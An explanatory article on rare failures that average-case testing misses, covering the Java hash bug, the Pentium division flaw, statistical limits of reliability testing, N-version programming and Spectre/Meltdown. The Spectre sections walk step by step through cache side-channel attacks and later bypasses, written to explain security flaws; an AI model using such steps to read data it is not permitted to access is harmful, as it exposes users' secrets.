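# Rare failures in complex systems that average-case testing misses

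## What average-case testing measures and what it leaves out

Engineers usually judge a complex system by running it on a sample of inputs and reporting a mean, such as the share of correct answers. This practice, called average-case testing, works well for common faults. A rare failure occurs on perhaps one input in a million or a billion, so most samples don't contain one, and one that does appear barely changes the mean. Some rare failures are harmless, but others lose data, leak secrets or crash a machine, and a system that runs billions of times a day will eventually encounter them. For decades, hardware and software engineers have searched for rare failures, estimated how often they happen and, in some cases, proved that they can't happen. Developers of machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, now use many of the same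 methods.

### A function that fails on one input

A hash table is a data structure that stores each item in a numbered slot and computes the slot number from the item. The programming language Java first converts the item, such as a string of text, into a hash code, an integer between −2³¹ and 2³¹ − 1. The program must then turn the hash code into a slot number from 0 to M − 1, where M is the number of slots. One natural way is to take the absolute value of the hash code, divide by M and keep the remainder. Sedgewick and Wayne call this version a "1-in-a-billion bug" in their lecture slides *3.4 Hash Tables*.

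The trouble comes from the number −2³¹. The largest positive value that fits into a 32-bit Java integer is 2³¹ − 1, so +2³¹ has no representation, and the absolute-value function returns −2³¹ unchanged. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal for a stricter version of the function, calls this "surprising, but true". With 97 slots, the code then computes slot number −66, which does not exist, and the program crashes. (If M is a power of two, the remainder happens to be 0 and nothing goes wrong, so a tester who picked M = 1,024 could never see the fault.)

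Suppose a tester runs this function on random 32-bit integers, each equally likely. The *test distribution* is the probability distribution from which the test inputs are drawn. The *failure region* is the set of inputs or conditions on which the system fails, which here contains a single input. The *failure probability* is the chance that one draw from a stated distribution falls in the failure region, here 1 in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. A *test oracle* is the check that decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. A reasonable oracle for this function checks that the result lies between 0 and M − 1.

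Average-case performance is the mean result over the test distribution. The function is right on more than 99.99999997% of draws from that distribution, but the program crashes on the least favourable input, which determines its worst-case performance.

### The arithmetic of scale

If each test fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

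1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to n × p as long as that product is small. Take p = one in a million. A suite of 1,000 tests has about a 0.1% chance of showing the failure, so 999 suites out of 1,000 would come back clean. (A clean result does put an upper limit on p, though at this size a loose one.) Then the system goes into use, and a billion uses produce about 1,000 failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models that pass for safe, whose harmful outputs are rare in any one sample but would occur at the scale of deployment.

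For the hash function, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of drawing −2³¹. Even 2³² random tests would find it only 63% of the time, because random draws repeat some integers and skip others. Testing every integer once takes the same 2³² runs and is certain to find it. This quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, a number with 39 digits.

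In 1994 the public learned that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain rare pairs of numbers incorrectly. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the definition of a lookup table on the chip. The table lacked 16 entries, five of which could cause a wrong answer. If every pattern of bits is equally likely in both numbers, about one division in 9 billion goes wrong. Intel assumed that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day and concluded that such a user would encounter an error about once every 27,000 years.

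IBM Research (1994) objected that spreadsheets don't contain random bit patterns. The dangerous divisors lie just below certain whole numbers, such as 3, and ordinary decimal arithmetic produces them fairly often. For example, a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 gets a result slightly under 3. From experiments with amounts in dollars and cents, IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 is dangerous and that one numerator in 100,000 triggers the error when divided by a dangerous divisor, which gives one bad division in 100 million. IBM also assumed 4.2 million divisions a day instead of 1,000, which gives an error every 24 days.

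The two companies' answers for the same chip and the same failure region differ by a factor of about 400,000. The change of distribution accounts for a factor of 90, and nearly all the rest comes from the assumed amount of use. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an analysis for the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, Gwennap thought IBM's case weak on both counts. IBM had ignored whole-number divisors, which are the most common and cannot directly cause the error, so he treated one in 100 million as "an extreme upper bound". Most of the 4.2 million divisions IBM assumed would also repeat the same calculations on the same data, whereas the formula above assumes independent draws. He added that IBM sold processors that competed with Intel's. His objections are good, but he also conceded that modelling the true distribution of numbers in real-world problems was close to impossible,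 which left the failure probability in actual use uncertain by a factor of up to 90.

### How a test suite misses a severe failure

Tests may never draw the failing input. Sometimes this is due to chance, but the test distribution can also give that input zero probability, and then running more tests doesn't help. Sedgewick and Wayne hash the words of *A Tale of Two Cities* to show how evenly Java spreads text over 97 slots. This is a sensible test of evenness, but the novel's vocabulary is fixed, so unless one of its words has the hash code −2³¹, repeating the test will never produce a crash.

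In other cases the tests include the failing input, but the oracle does not check the property that fails. An oracle that only required the slot number to be smaller than M would accept −66. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls this a miss and distinguishes it from a false alarm, in which the tester believes that a program has failed although it behaved properly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines an oracle as sound if every behaviour it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct behaviour. It says that in general no oracle can be both. It also counts far more than a program's output as observable, including its running time, heat and power use. An oracle that compares only outputs would miss a processor that returns the right value throughout a test suite but lets an attacker infer secrets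 from its timing.

An attacker can also choose inputs that are rare in the test distribution. The string "polygenelubricants" has the hash code −2³¹. Hardly anyone would type it by chance, but someone who knows about it can crash a program that contains the faulty function on the first attempt. Chosen inputs can also slow a program down. Finding an item in a hash table takes about three to five comparisons on average if the items are spread evenly over the slots, but if they all land in one slot, the program may have to check them one by one. In Java, "Aa" and "BB" have the same hash code, so an attacker can join N of these blocks in any combination to make 2ᴺ different strings that all share a slot. Sedgewick and Wayne cite a 2003 demonstration by Crosby and Wallach in which chosen packets overwhelmed a network-monitoring server while using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem.

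A change in how a system is used can have the same effect without an attacker. Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006) described a fault in binary search, the standard way to look up a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The program finds each midpoint by adding two positions and dividing by two. In a list of about a billion items or more, the sum can exceed the largest integer the program can store and come out negative. No number of tests on smaller lists would have caught this. Jon Bentley published a version with the fault in a 1980s textbook, when lists of that size were inconceivable. Bloch's own version was in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

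### What a mean hides

A failure rate counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. Suppose system A fails on 1% of uses and does 1 unit of harm each time, while system B fails once in a million uses and does 10 million units. B's failure rate is 10,000 times lower than A's, but its expected harm per use is 1,000 times higher. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units for A and 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10 units for B. Measuring mean harm instead of the failure rate doesn't solve the problem when the sample is small. In 1,000 tests, A fails about ten times, so its estimated mean harm is near 0.01. B almost certainly doesn't fail at all, so its estimate is zero.

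Real costs are also harder to predict than these. Gwennap expected that Intel's replacement programme would probably cost less than $10 million, while the figure in the title of the 2024 account is $475 million.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) puts the point generally: where losses have a long tail, the object of interest is the tail and the mean does not summarise it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to build severity into the testing of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or issuing refunds. A mean success rate, they note, does not separate a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. Their safety score is

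1 − (probability of a violation) × (expected severity, given a violation)

and they keep it out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still average well.

The decomposition is sound, but the severity scale limits what it can show. The scale runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. If A's failures are minor and B's are grave, A scores 0.9975 and B scores 0.999999, so B still looks better. The sample is also small. Rabanser and colleagues analysed violations in detail on a customer-service benchmark with 26 tasks, and each agent ran each task five times. A violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have only about a 12% chance of appearing in 130 independent runs. They found that high-severity violations were rare among the 15 models they tested, but this is weak evidence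 about violations that any one model commits in far fewer than one in a hundred runs.

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues gave an early statement of the whole problem in machine learning in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021); Greer's *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models* (2022) has a near-identical abstract. Developers usually test a trained model by its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training and generally drawn from the same source. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that this figure averages in three ways, by giving equal weight to every example, every context and every type of error. If few of the test photographs include people, an image model's errors on people barely affect its score. A stop-sign detector's error counts the same whether or not a cyclist is in the picture. A driving system's error counts the same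 whether it misclassifies a can on the street or a pedestrian. A model with 99% accuracy can therefore have severe faults in the remaining 1%, and they say that relying on accuracy actively discourages developers from looking there. Tests on data from a different source have the same problem, because they also measure an error rate against some reference distribution.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues make this argument without experiments and don't measure how much anyone is discouraged. Their remedy, taken from software engineering, is to write test cases for particular corner cases, rank them by severity, and test the model as part of the larger system. This should catch the corner cases that somebody thought of, but it gives no method for discovering the others or estimating how often they will occur in use.

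### Finding, estimating and proving

Finding a failure means producing an input that triggers it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers software-controlled machines, calls this task falsification. A found failure is hard to dispute. In 1994, anyone with a faulty Pentium could type (4195835 / 3145727) × 3145727 into a spreadsheet and get 4195579 instead of 4195835. Some searches don't require running the program. CodeQL's *Incorrect absolute value of random number* and Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative* document automatic checks that flag forms of the absolute-value mistake in source code. With one known failure, a tester can claim that the system fails and can usually start on a repair, but can't say how often the failure happens. A search that finds nothing supports even less, since it may have missed the inputs that cause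 failures.

Estimating the failure probability requires a distribution as well as an oracle. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* makes the distribution explicit with a model p(X) of how likely each sequence of disturbances in the environment is. With the same model, a tester can also look for the most likely failure instead of any failure, a task between search and estimation. An estimate lets the tester claim a failure rate, with a margin of error, for the stated distribution, which the 2020 survey describes as important for acceptance and certification. Intel's figure was such a claim. Gwennap reports that it agreed with the results of more than a trillion test divisions. At one error in 9 billion, a trillion divisions would contain about 110 wrong answers, enough for a fair estimate of the rate under uniform bit patterns but not of the rate in spreadsheets. Some methods combine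 search and estimation. *Part-X* searches for failures and also computes the probability that undiscovered failing behaviour exists.

A proof covers every input. Sedgewick and Wayne's corrected hash function sets the sign bit of the hash code to zero before taking the remainder, so the result can't be negative for any hash code or number of slots. The tester can then claim that this failure is impossible, regardless of the input distribution or whether an attacker picks the inputs. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, presents falsification and probability estimation before formal methods.

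A proof covers only the property it states, on the machine it assumes. The corrected hash function can put every item into the same slot, and nobody had proved that it wouldn't. Bentley had proved his binary search correct, but he described the midpoint as the average of two positions, which holds for mathematical integers and fails for 32-bit integers when the sum is too large. Bloch's first repair for the C language had a similar gap. It relied on the result of an overflowing sum, which the C99 standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed this out.

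## How much testing a small failure probability requires

A run of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure probability. Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from the test distribution and the system passes on all of them. If the failure probability is p, a clean run like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which a clean run would have been less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

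(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests the upper limit is 0.3%. If the true failure probability is one in a million, that limit is 3,000 times too high, and only more tests will bring it down. (For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.)

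By the same rule, a tester needs about 3/p tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure probability rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers then repair the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the repaired program is a new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests to run on the version of the software that the claim covers.

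### Miles and flight hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as one test, showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

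That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match them. Google's test fleet had already driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, but it had 11 crashes.

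At the same speed, a larger fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six weeks, but putting that many cars on public roads would already amount to deploying them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety before release, and recommended adding other methods such as simulation.

Aircraft software has to meet a stricter target. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The official figure excluded software faults, which was one of their objections. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that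 rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of testing with one unit or 340 years with 1,000 units.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, makes this argument with a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin complained that the RAND report mentions neither of these earlier papers.

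### Extrapolating from repaired bugs

Developers normally repair a program when it fails, and they can try to estimate its reliability from how fast it improves. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to past failures and extending it. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on published data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

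If a flight-control program handles ten inputs a second, the target allows about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The fitted line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take an expected 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the expected time to find the last required bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All of these estimates assume that the fitted line continues far beyond the data.

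Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the program's mean time to failure at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Their explanation is that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most of the models ignore.

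The one exception is systems that receive very few inputs, because the rule of three is based on the number of inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough even for their target. They doubted that this would help with real-time control, where inputs arrive many times a second and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

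Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that very long test runs on emulators had become feasible. They thought the doubt now lay in the equipment that runs the tests and in the test oracle. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the true upper limit on the failure probability is double the calculated one. If it can't recognise a certain kind of failure, even a billion clean tests put no upper limit on the probability of that kind.

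Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini reported that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never let an assessor assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so the plant needs separate protection. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. Avionics guidance instead set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy numbers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes similar wording from the guidance on reliability models. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by a method that can't establish it.

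### What a clean record supports

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but an operator may want to know how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered this question with Bayesian statistics. An observer first judges how plausible each failure rate is (the prior distribution), then updates that judgment with the test results.

They first took an observer for whom every failure rate is equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system survives another t hours is

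t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the observer gives even odds on another 1,000 hours and about one chance in 1,000 on another million. Even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion clean hours first. (With this prior the observer is also 95% sure that the rate is below 3/t₀, so the rule of three comes out again.)

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody really regards every failure rate as equally plausible. They therefore worked out what an observer must believe before a 1,000-hour test to be 50% sure afterward that the system will survive a million hours. In their example, the observer must start out 46% sure, and passing the test raises this only to 50%.

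### Adding evidence about the design

Assessors can base a prior on what they may know about how the developers worked, how similar products performed and which properties have been proved. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for using such evidence without claiming to know more than it supports. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that with few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one. The assessor therefore states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion.

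A simple case shows how much this can save. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the system has no relevant fault at all, and wants to be 95% sure that its failure probability is at most p. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining belief, 1 − θ, just above p, where the system is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. After n clean tests, the confidence is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e⁻ⁿᵖ)

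Setting this to 0.95 gives the number of tests. The table shows the result for the human fatality rate and for one failure in a billion hours.

| Prior confidence in no fault | Tests needed | Miles without a death | Years on one unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.1/p | 472 million | 587,000 |
| 50% | 2.9/p | 270 million | 336,000 |
| 90% | 0.75/p | 69 million | 85,000 |
| 94% | 0.19/p | 18 million | 22,000 |

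Strong prior evidence greatly reduces the testing needed for the driving target. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise says that relatively high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible. Testing for the aviation target remains infeasible unless the assessor was already practically 95% sure that the system met it. An assessor with weak prior confidence needs more tests than the rule of three gives, which is reasonable for a method based on worst-case assumptions.

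Nobody could be 90% sure that a self-driving car will never cause a death, but the calculation above can also start from a weaker belief. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit, the number of tests rises by just 11%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to systems that do fail in operation.

The 90% is much harder to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all n of its previous products. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90% requires eight successes. But a success here means a product that reached the required reliability, and for the strictest targets nobody can observe that either. The next product must also resemble the earlier ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity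 between programs. In 2011 they still found progress on these problems disappointing. For example, nobody was collecting data on how often a property that someone had "proved" turned out to be false.

The basic method also assumes that tests are independent. If failures come in blocks of ten consecutive tests, 3,000 clean tests provide about as much information as 300, and the upper limit on the failure probability is 1% instead of 0.1%. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) therefore let the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed, and also asked the assessor for a prior confidence about this dependence.

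When software changes, evidence from testing the earlier version may not apply to the new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that carries this evidence over by assuming that the change was an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which an operator at first claims only a short period of safe operation, then extends the claim as evidence accumulates. This limits the early risk, but the first users are still exposed to it while the operator gathers evidence.

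### Why redundancy does not multiply small probabilities

Engineers make reliable hardware from less reliable parts by running several copies and taking a majority vote. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions each fail on one run in a million. If they fail independently, a given pair fails together once in 10¹² runs, so with three possible pairs the system fails about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, its failure probability over an hour is about one in 100 million, and testers only have to measure rates of one in a million to establish this. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the failure probability for the same three programs between zero and about 1%.

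Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, working independently, and the experimenters ran them on a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. If their failures were independent, two or more versions would be expected to fail on the same test at most about 170 times. Knight and Leveson found substantially more of these shared failures, enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

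Part of the reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. But versions can fail together even when they share no mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

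Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, and Butler and Finelli reported that other researchers had confirmed the main result. Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless read the experiments as evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, though by much less than if the versions failed independently.

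It is hard to measure how often very reliable versions of a program fail together. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and predict one system failure in about 3 billion hours, more than 300 times the true interval. Experiments can refute independence when failures are frequent enough to observe, but they can't establish it for failures too rare to appear in testing.

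The question has come up again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Cost was a major obstacle to the technique, but lowering it doesn't make the hard inputs any easier to handle.

### One fault, many failure rates

All these calculations assume a distribution of use, and the Pentium division bug shows how much their results depend on it. The chip divided by a method called SRT, which works like long division. At each step, it used the divisor and the current remainder to look up the next digit of the answer in a table. Some combinations can never occur, so the designers could leave those entries at zero. Another 16 entries should have held nonzero values, but the chip had zeros there too.

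The cause is disputed. Willamette University's *The Pentium Problem* quotes Intel's explanation that a script failed to copy a few entries into the chip, but also reports a claim that someone had wrongly proved the chip would never use those entries.

If one in 9 billion random divisions produces an error, a tester would need to run 27 billion of them for a 95% chance of seeing an error, by the rule of three. Intel's own testing found the bug in May 1994, according to *Intel's $475 million error*. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found it independently while computing a sum over pairs of prime numbers and made it public that autumn.

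IBM's estimate of one error in 100 million divisions reduces the number of test divisions needed from 27 billion to 300 million. Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt put the rate at one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers and one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications. At one in 3,000, about 9,000 divisions would be enough.

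Intel's 27,000 years and IBM's 24 days are also based on different amounts of use, so neither figure depends on the chip alone. IBM added that 100,000 customers who each calculated for 15 minutes a day would together see about 4,000 errors a day.

Mileage figures have the same limitation. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is an average across all roads, weather and drivers. In the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, Koopman warns against comparing cars that drive in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones. If a fleet drove its 275 million miles only on dry city streets in daylight, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its fatality rate there, but not on an icy motorway at night.

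## How speculative execution leaks data while passing functional tests

Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws made public in January 2018, let a program read data it has no permission to read, such as another program's passwords. Unlike the faulty Pentium, the affected processors returned correct answers. Both flaws came from design techniques that processor makers had used for more than 20 years.

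### Caches, branch prediction and speculative execution

A processor can add two numbers in well under a nanosecond, but fetching a number from main memory takes around 100 nanoseconds. To avoid most of these waits, the processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small memory on the chip that it can read in a few nanoseconds or less. Data enters the cache in blocks called lines, usually of 64 bytes. A program gets the same number whether or not the number is cached, but it gets a cached number sooner.

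Programs also contain branches, where the next instruction depends on a condition. If the condition involves a number still being fetched from main memory, waiting for it could take as long as running several hundred instructions. So a circuit called the branch predictor records which way each branch went before, and the processor starts on the likelier path without waiting. Running instructions before knowing whether they are needed is called speculative execution. If the prediction was right, the work is already done; otherwise, the processor discards the results and continues on the correct path. Trujillo and Yan explain in *TONTOU* that predictions are usually right, so the practice makes processors much faster.

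An indirect branch jumps to an address that the program computes or looks up, so it can have many possible destinations. The processor predicts the address from the branch target buffer, a table of earlier destinations.

When the processor discards a wrong path, it restores the values that the program can read, but any lines that the path fetched stay in the cache.

### From a wrong prediction to a leaked secret

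Those leftover lines form a side channel, an unintended physical or timing trace from which an attacker can infer secret data. Suppose a program holds an array of 16 numbers and lets users request any of them by position. It first checks that the position is within the array. Without this bounds check, a request for position 1,000 would read unrelated memory, which might contain a password.

The attacker asks for valid positions many times, and the predictor records that the check always succeeds. Then the attacker asks for position 1,000 while the array's length is not in the cache, so the check takes about 100 nanoseconds. Meanwhile, the processor follows the prediction and reads the byte at position 1,000. If that byte is 83, the code for the letter S, and the program's next step uses the value to pick an entry from a second table, the processor fetches entry 83 into the cache. When the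 check finishes and fails, the processor discards everything it computed on the wrong path, and the program rejects the request as its author intended.

Entry 83 is still in the cache. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries that a byte could have selected. If the attacker flushed the table from the cache beforehand and each entry has its own cache line, 255 reads are slow and one is fast. The fast read reveals the byte, and the attacker moves on to position 1,001. *PerSpectron* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, gives the same sequence in its description of Spectre variant 1.

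Spectre variant 2 mistrains an indirect branch instead. The victim program speculatively jumps to an address the attacker chose, where a few existing instructions happen to access memory in a way that depends on a secret. Researchers call these instructions a disclosure gadget.

Meltdown works without a wrong prediction. Every memory access has to pass a permission check, which should stop ordinary programs from reading the operating system's data. *PerSpectron* explains that affected processors made this check late and raised an error only when the instruction's result was about to become final. Until then, later instructions could use the forbidden value to select a cache line. In Meltdown the attacker's own program reads forbidden data, whereas in Spectre the victim program reads data it is allowed to read, but at the wrong moment. Designers could repair Meltdown by withholding the data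 until the check is complete, but they could not simply remove prediction, which Spectre exploits.

### Why decades of validation did not reveal it

A functional test of a processor runs a program and compares the final contents of registers and memory with what the instruction set specifies. In the example above, all of them are correct. A test suite could have contained the entire attack, and the processor would still have passed, because the oracle compared only these values. (Zenbleed, a 2023 flaw in AMD processors, was easier to catch in this respect because it put wrong values into registers.)

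Timing measurements would have exposed the difference, but testers had no rule to check them against. An instruction-set specification defines what each instruction computes but not how long it takes, so a read that takes one nanosecond and a read that takes 100 are equally correct. Researchers have since begun to write such rules, called leakage contracts.

Engineers also measured speed, but speed benchmarks favour speculation, and a wrong prediction appeared in the results only as a little lost time. Horn noted in *Exploiting Branch Target Injection*, a set of slides on variant 2, that designers expect some predictions to be wrong, which makes it "unnecessary for correctness" to give every branch its own entry in the branch target buffer. Branches in different programs can therefore share an entry, much as different strings can share a slot in a hash table. This is a sensible saving for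 a designer concerned with correctness and speed.

*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, Google, 2019) argued that these leaks are "not mere bugs". The processors worked as designed, but their makers had never stated a requirement that discarded work leave no measurable trace, so they could not test for it.

Even with a suitable timing check, a tester would have needed the right inputs. Wrong predictions happen all the time in ordinary programs, but variant 1 also requires an out-of-range request, a slow bounds check and a later memory access that depends on the secret. Someone must then time the cache before other activity overwrites it. Ordinary programs almost never produce this combination by chance, and if one did, nobody would be timing the cache. An attacker can set up all of these conditions and repeat them thousands of times a second. The failure probability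 in normal use is therefore a poor measure of the danger, as with "polygenelubricants" and the hash function.

### How several groups found the flaws in 2017

Google Project Zero, a security research team that included Jann Horn, reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. Ten other researchers reported them before the flaws became public. In all, three teams found Meltdown and two found Spectre.

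Horn's slides outline the reasoning behind variant 2. The processor looks up a prediction using only part of the branch's address, sometimes combined with a condensed record of recent branches. Many processors also did not record which program or user a stored prediction came from. An earlier paper, "Jump over ASLR", had used these shared predictions to work out where another program's code was in memory, which operating systems randomise to make attacks harder. If one program can detect another's predictions, it may also be able to plant predictions for the other program to use. Horn wanted to read a host computer's memory from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent to customers.

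Project Zero's researchers began with an account of how the processor works and asked what a wrong prediction would leave behind. Random testing would have been very unlikely to lead them to the idea. They then had to confirm it by experiment, and built working exploits for a few Intel and AMD models. The Spectre paper likewise combined established methods from earlier kinds of attack, including cache timing. With so many of the parts already published, it is less surprising that separate groups put them together in the same year.

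### Repairs that left gaps

Programmers can block variant 1 by placing an instruction that halts speculation after a bounds check, or by masking the array index so that it stays within bounds even when the processor speculates wrongly. They have to find every check that needs this protection. Variant 2 has been harder to contain, and Trujillo and Yan trace a long series of fixes and bypasses.

The first widely used repair, retpoline, replaced indirect branches with return instructions, whose predictions were easier to control. The Retbleed attack broke it. AMD responded with a repair called jmp2ret, which the Inception attack broke, and then replaced jmp2ret with safe-ret. Intel meanwhile built hardware that separates the operating system's predictions from those of ordinary programs, but attackers could still influence predictions through the shared record of recent branches. *Branch Privilege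 Injection* showed that Intel's predictors update with a delay, which an attacker could exploit to give a planted prediction the operating system's privilege level. Researchers published three further results in August and September 2026.

**TONTOU.** Many of these repairs clean or isolate the predictor before the operating system relies on it. Trujillo and Yan, both at MIT, noticed that some time always passes between the cleaning and the protected branch. With AMD's safe-ret, the gap is only two instructions long. They got into it with interrupts, which briefly pause a program while the processor handles a timer or a network packet. Ordinary programs can set timers, so an attacker can choose roughly when an interrupt arrives. While the processor handles the interrupt, the predictor picks up new entries, which the branch then uses.

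Trujillo and Yan's test machines already handled 100 to 1,000 interrupts a second. If the gap lasts one nanosecond, 1,000 randomly timed interrupts a second would hit it on about one pass in a million. Trujillo and Yan aimed the timer and lengthened the gap, and about 2% of their attempts hit it while the processor's registers held useful values.

Trujillo and Yan tested two AMD and two Intel processors with all default protections on, using test code added to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The attack caused the intended misprediction in 0.75% of attempts on AMD's Zen 2, 0.22% on Intel's Arrow Lake and 0.037% on Intel's older Cascade Lake. It never did so in 10 million attempts on AMD's Zen 4. By the rule of three, this puts the chance below about one in 3 million per attempt, if the attempts were independent. But when they changed the test code to run several return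 instructions in a row, mispredictions appeared on Zen 4 too. The limit applied only to one fixed sequence of instructions, and an attacker can try others.

Results also differed between generations of Intel chips. On Raptor Lake, an older processor with nominally the same hardware protection as Arrow Lake, the Intel version of the attack produced no mispredictions. Trujillo and Yan suspect that Intel implemented the protection differently in the newer chip.

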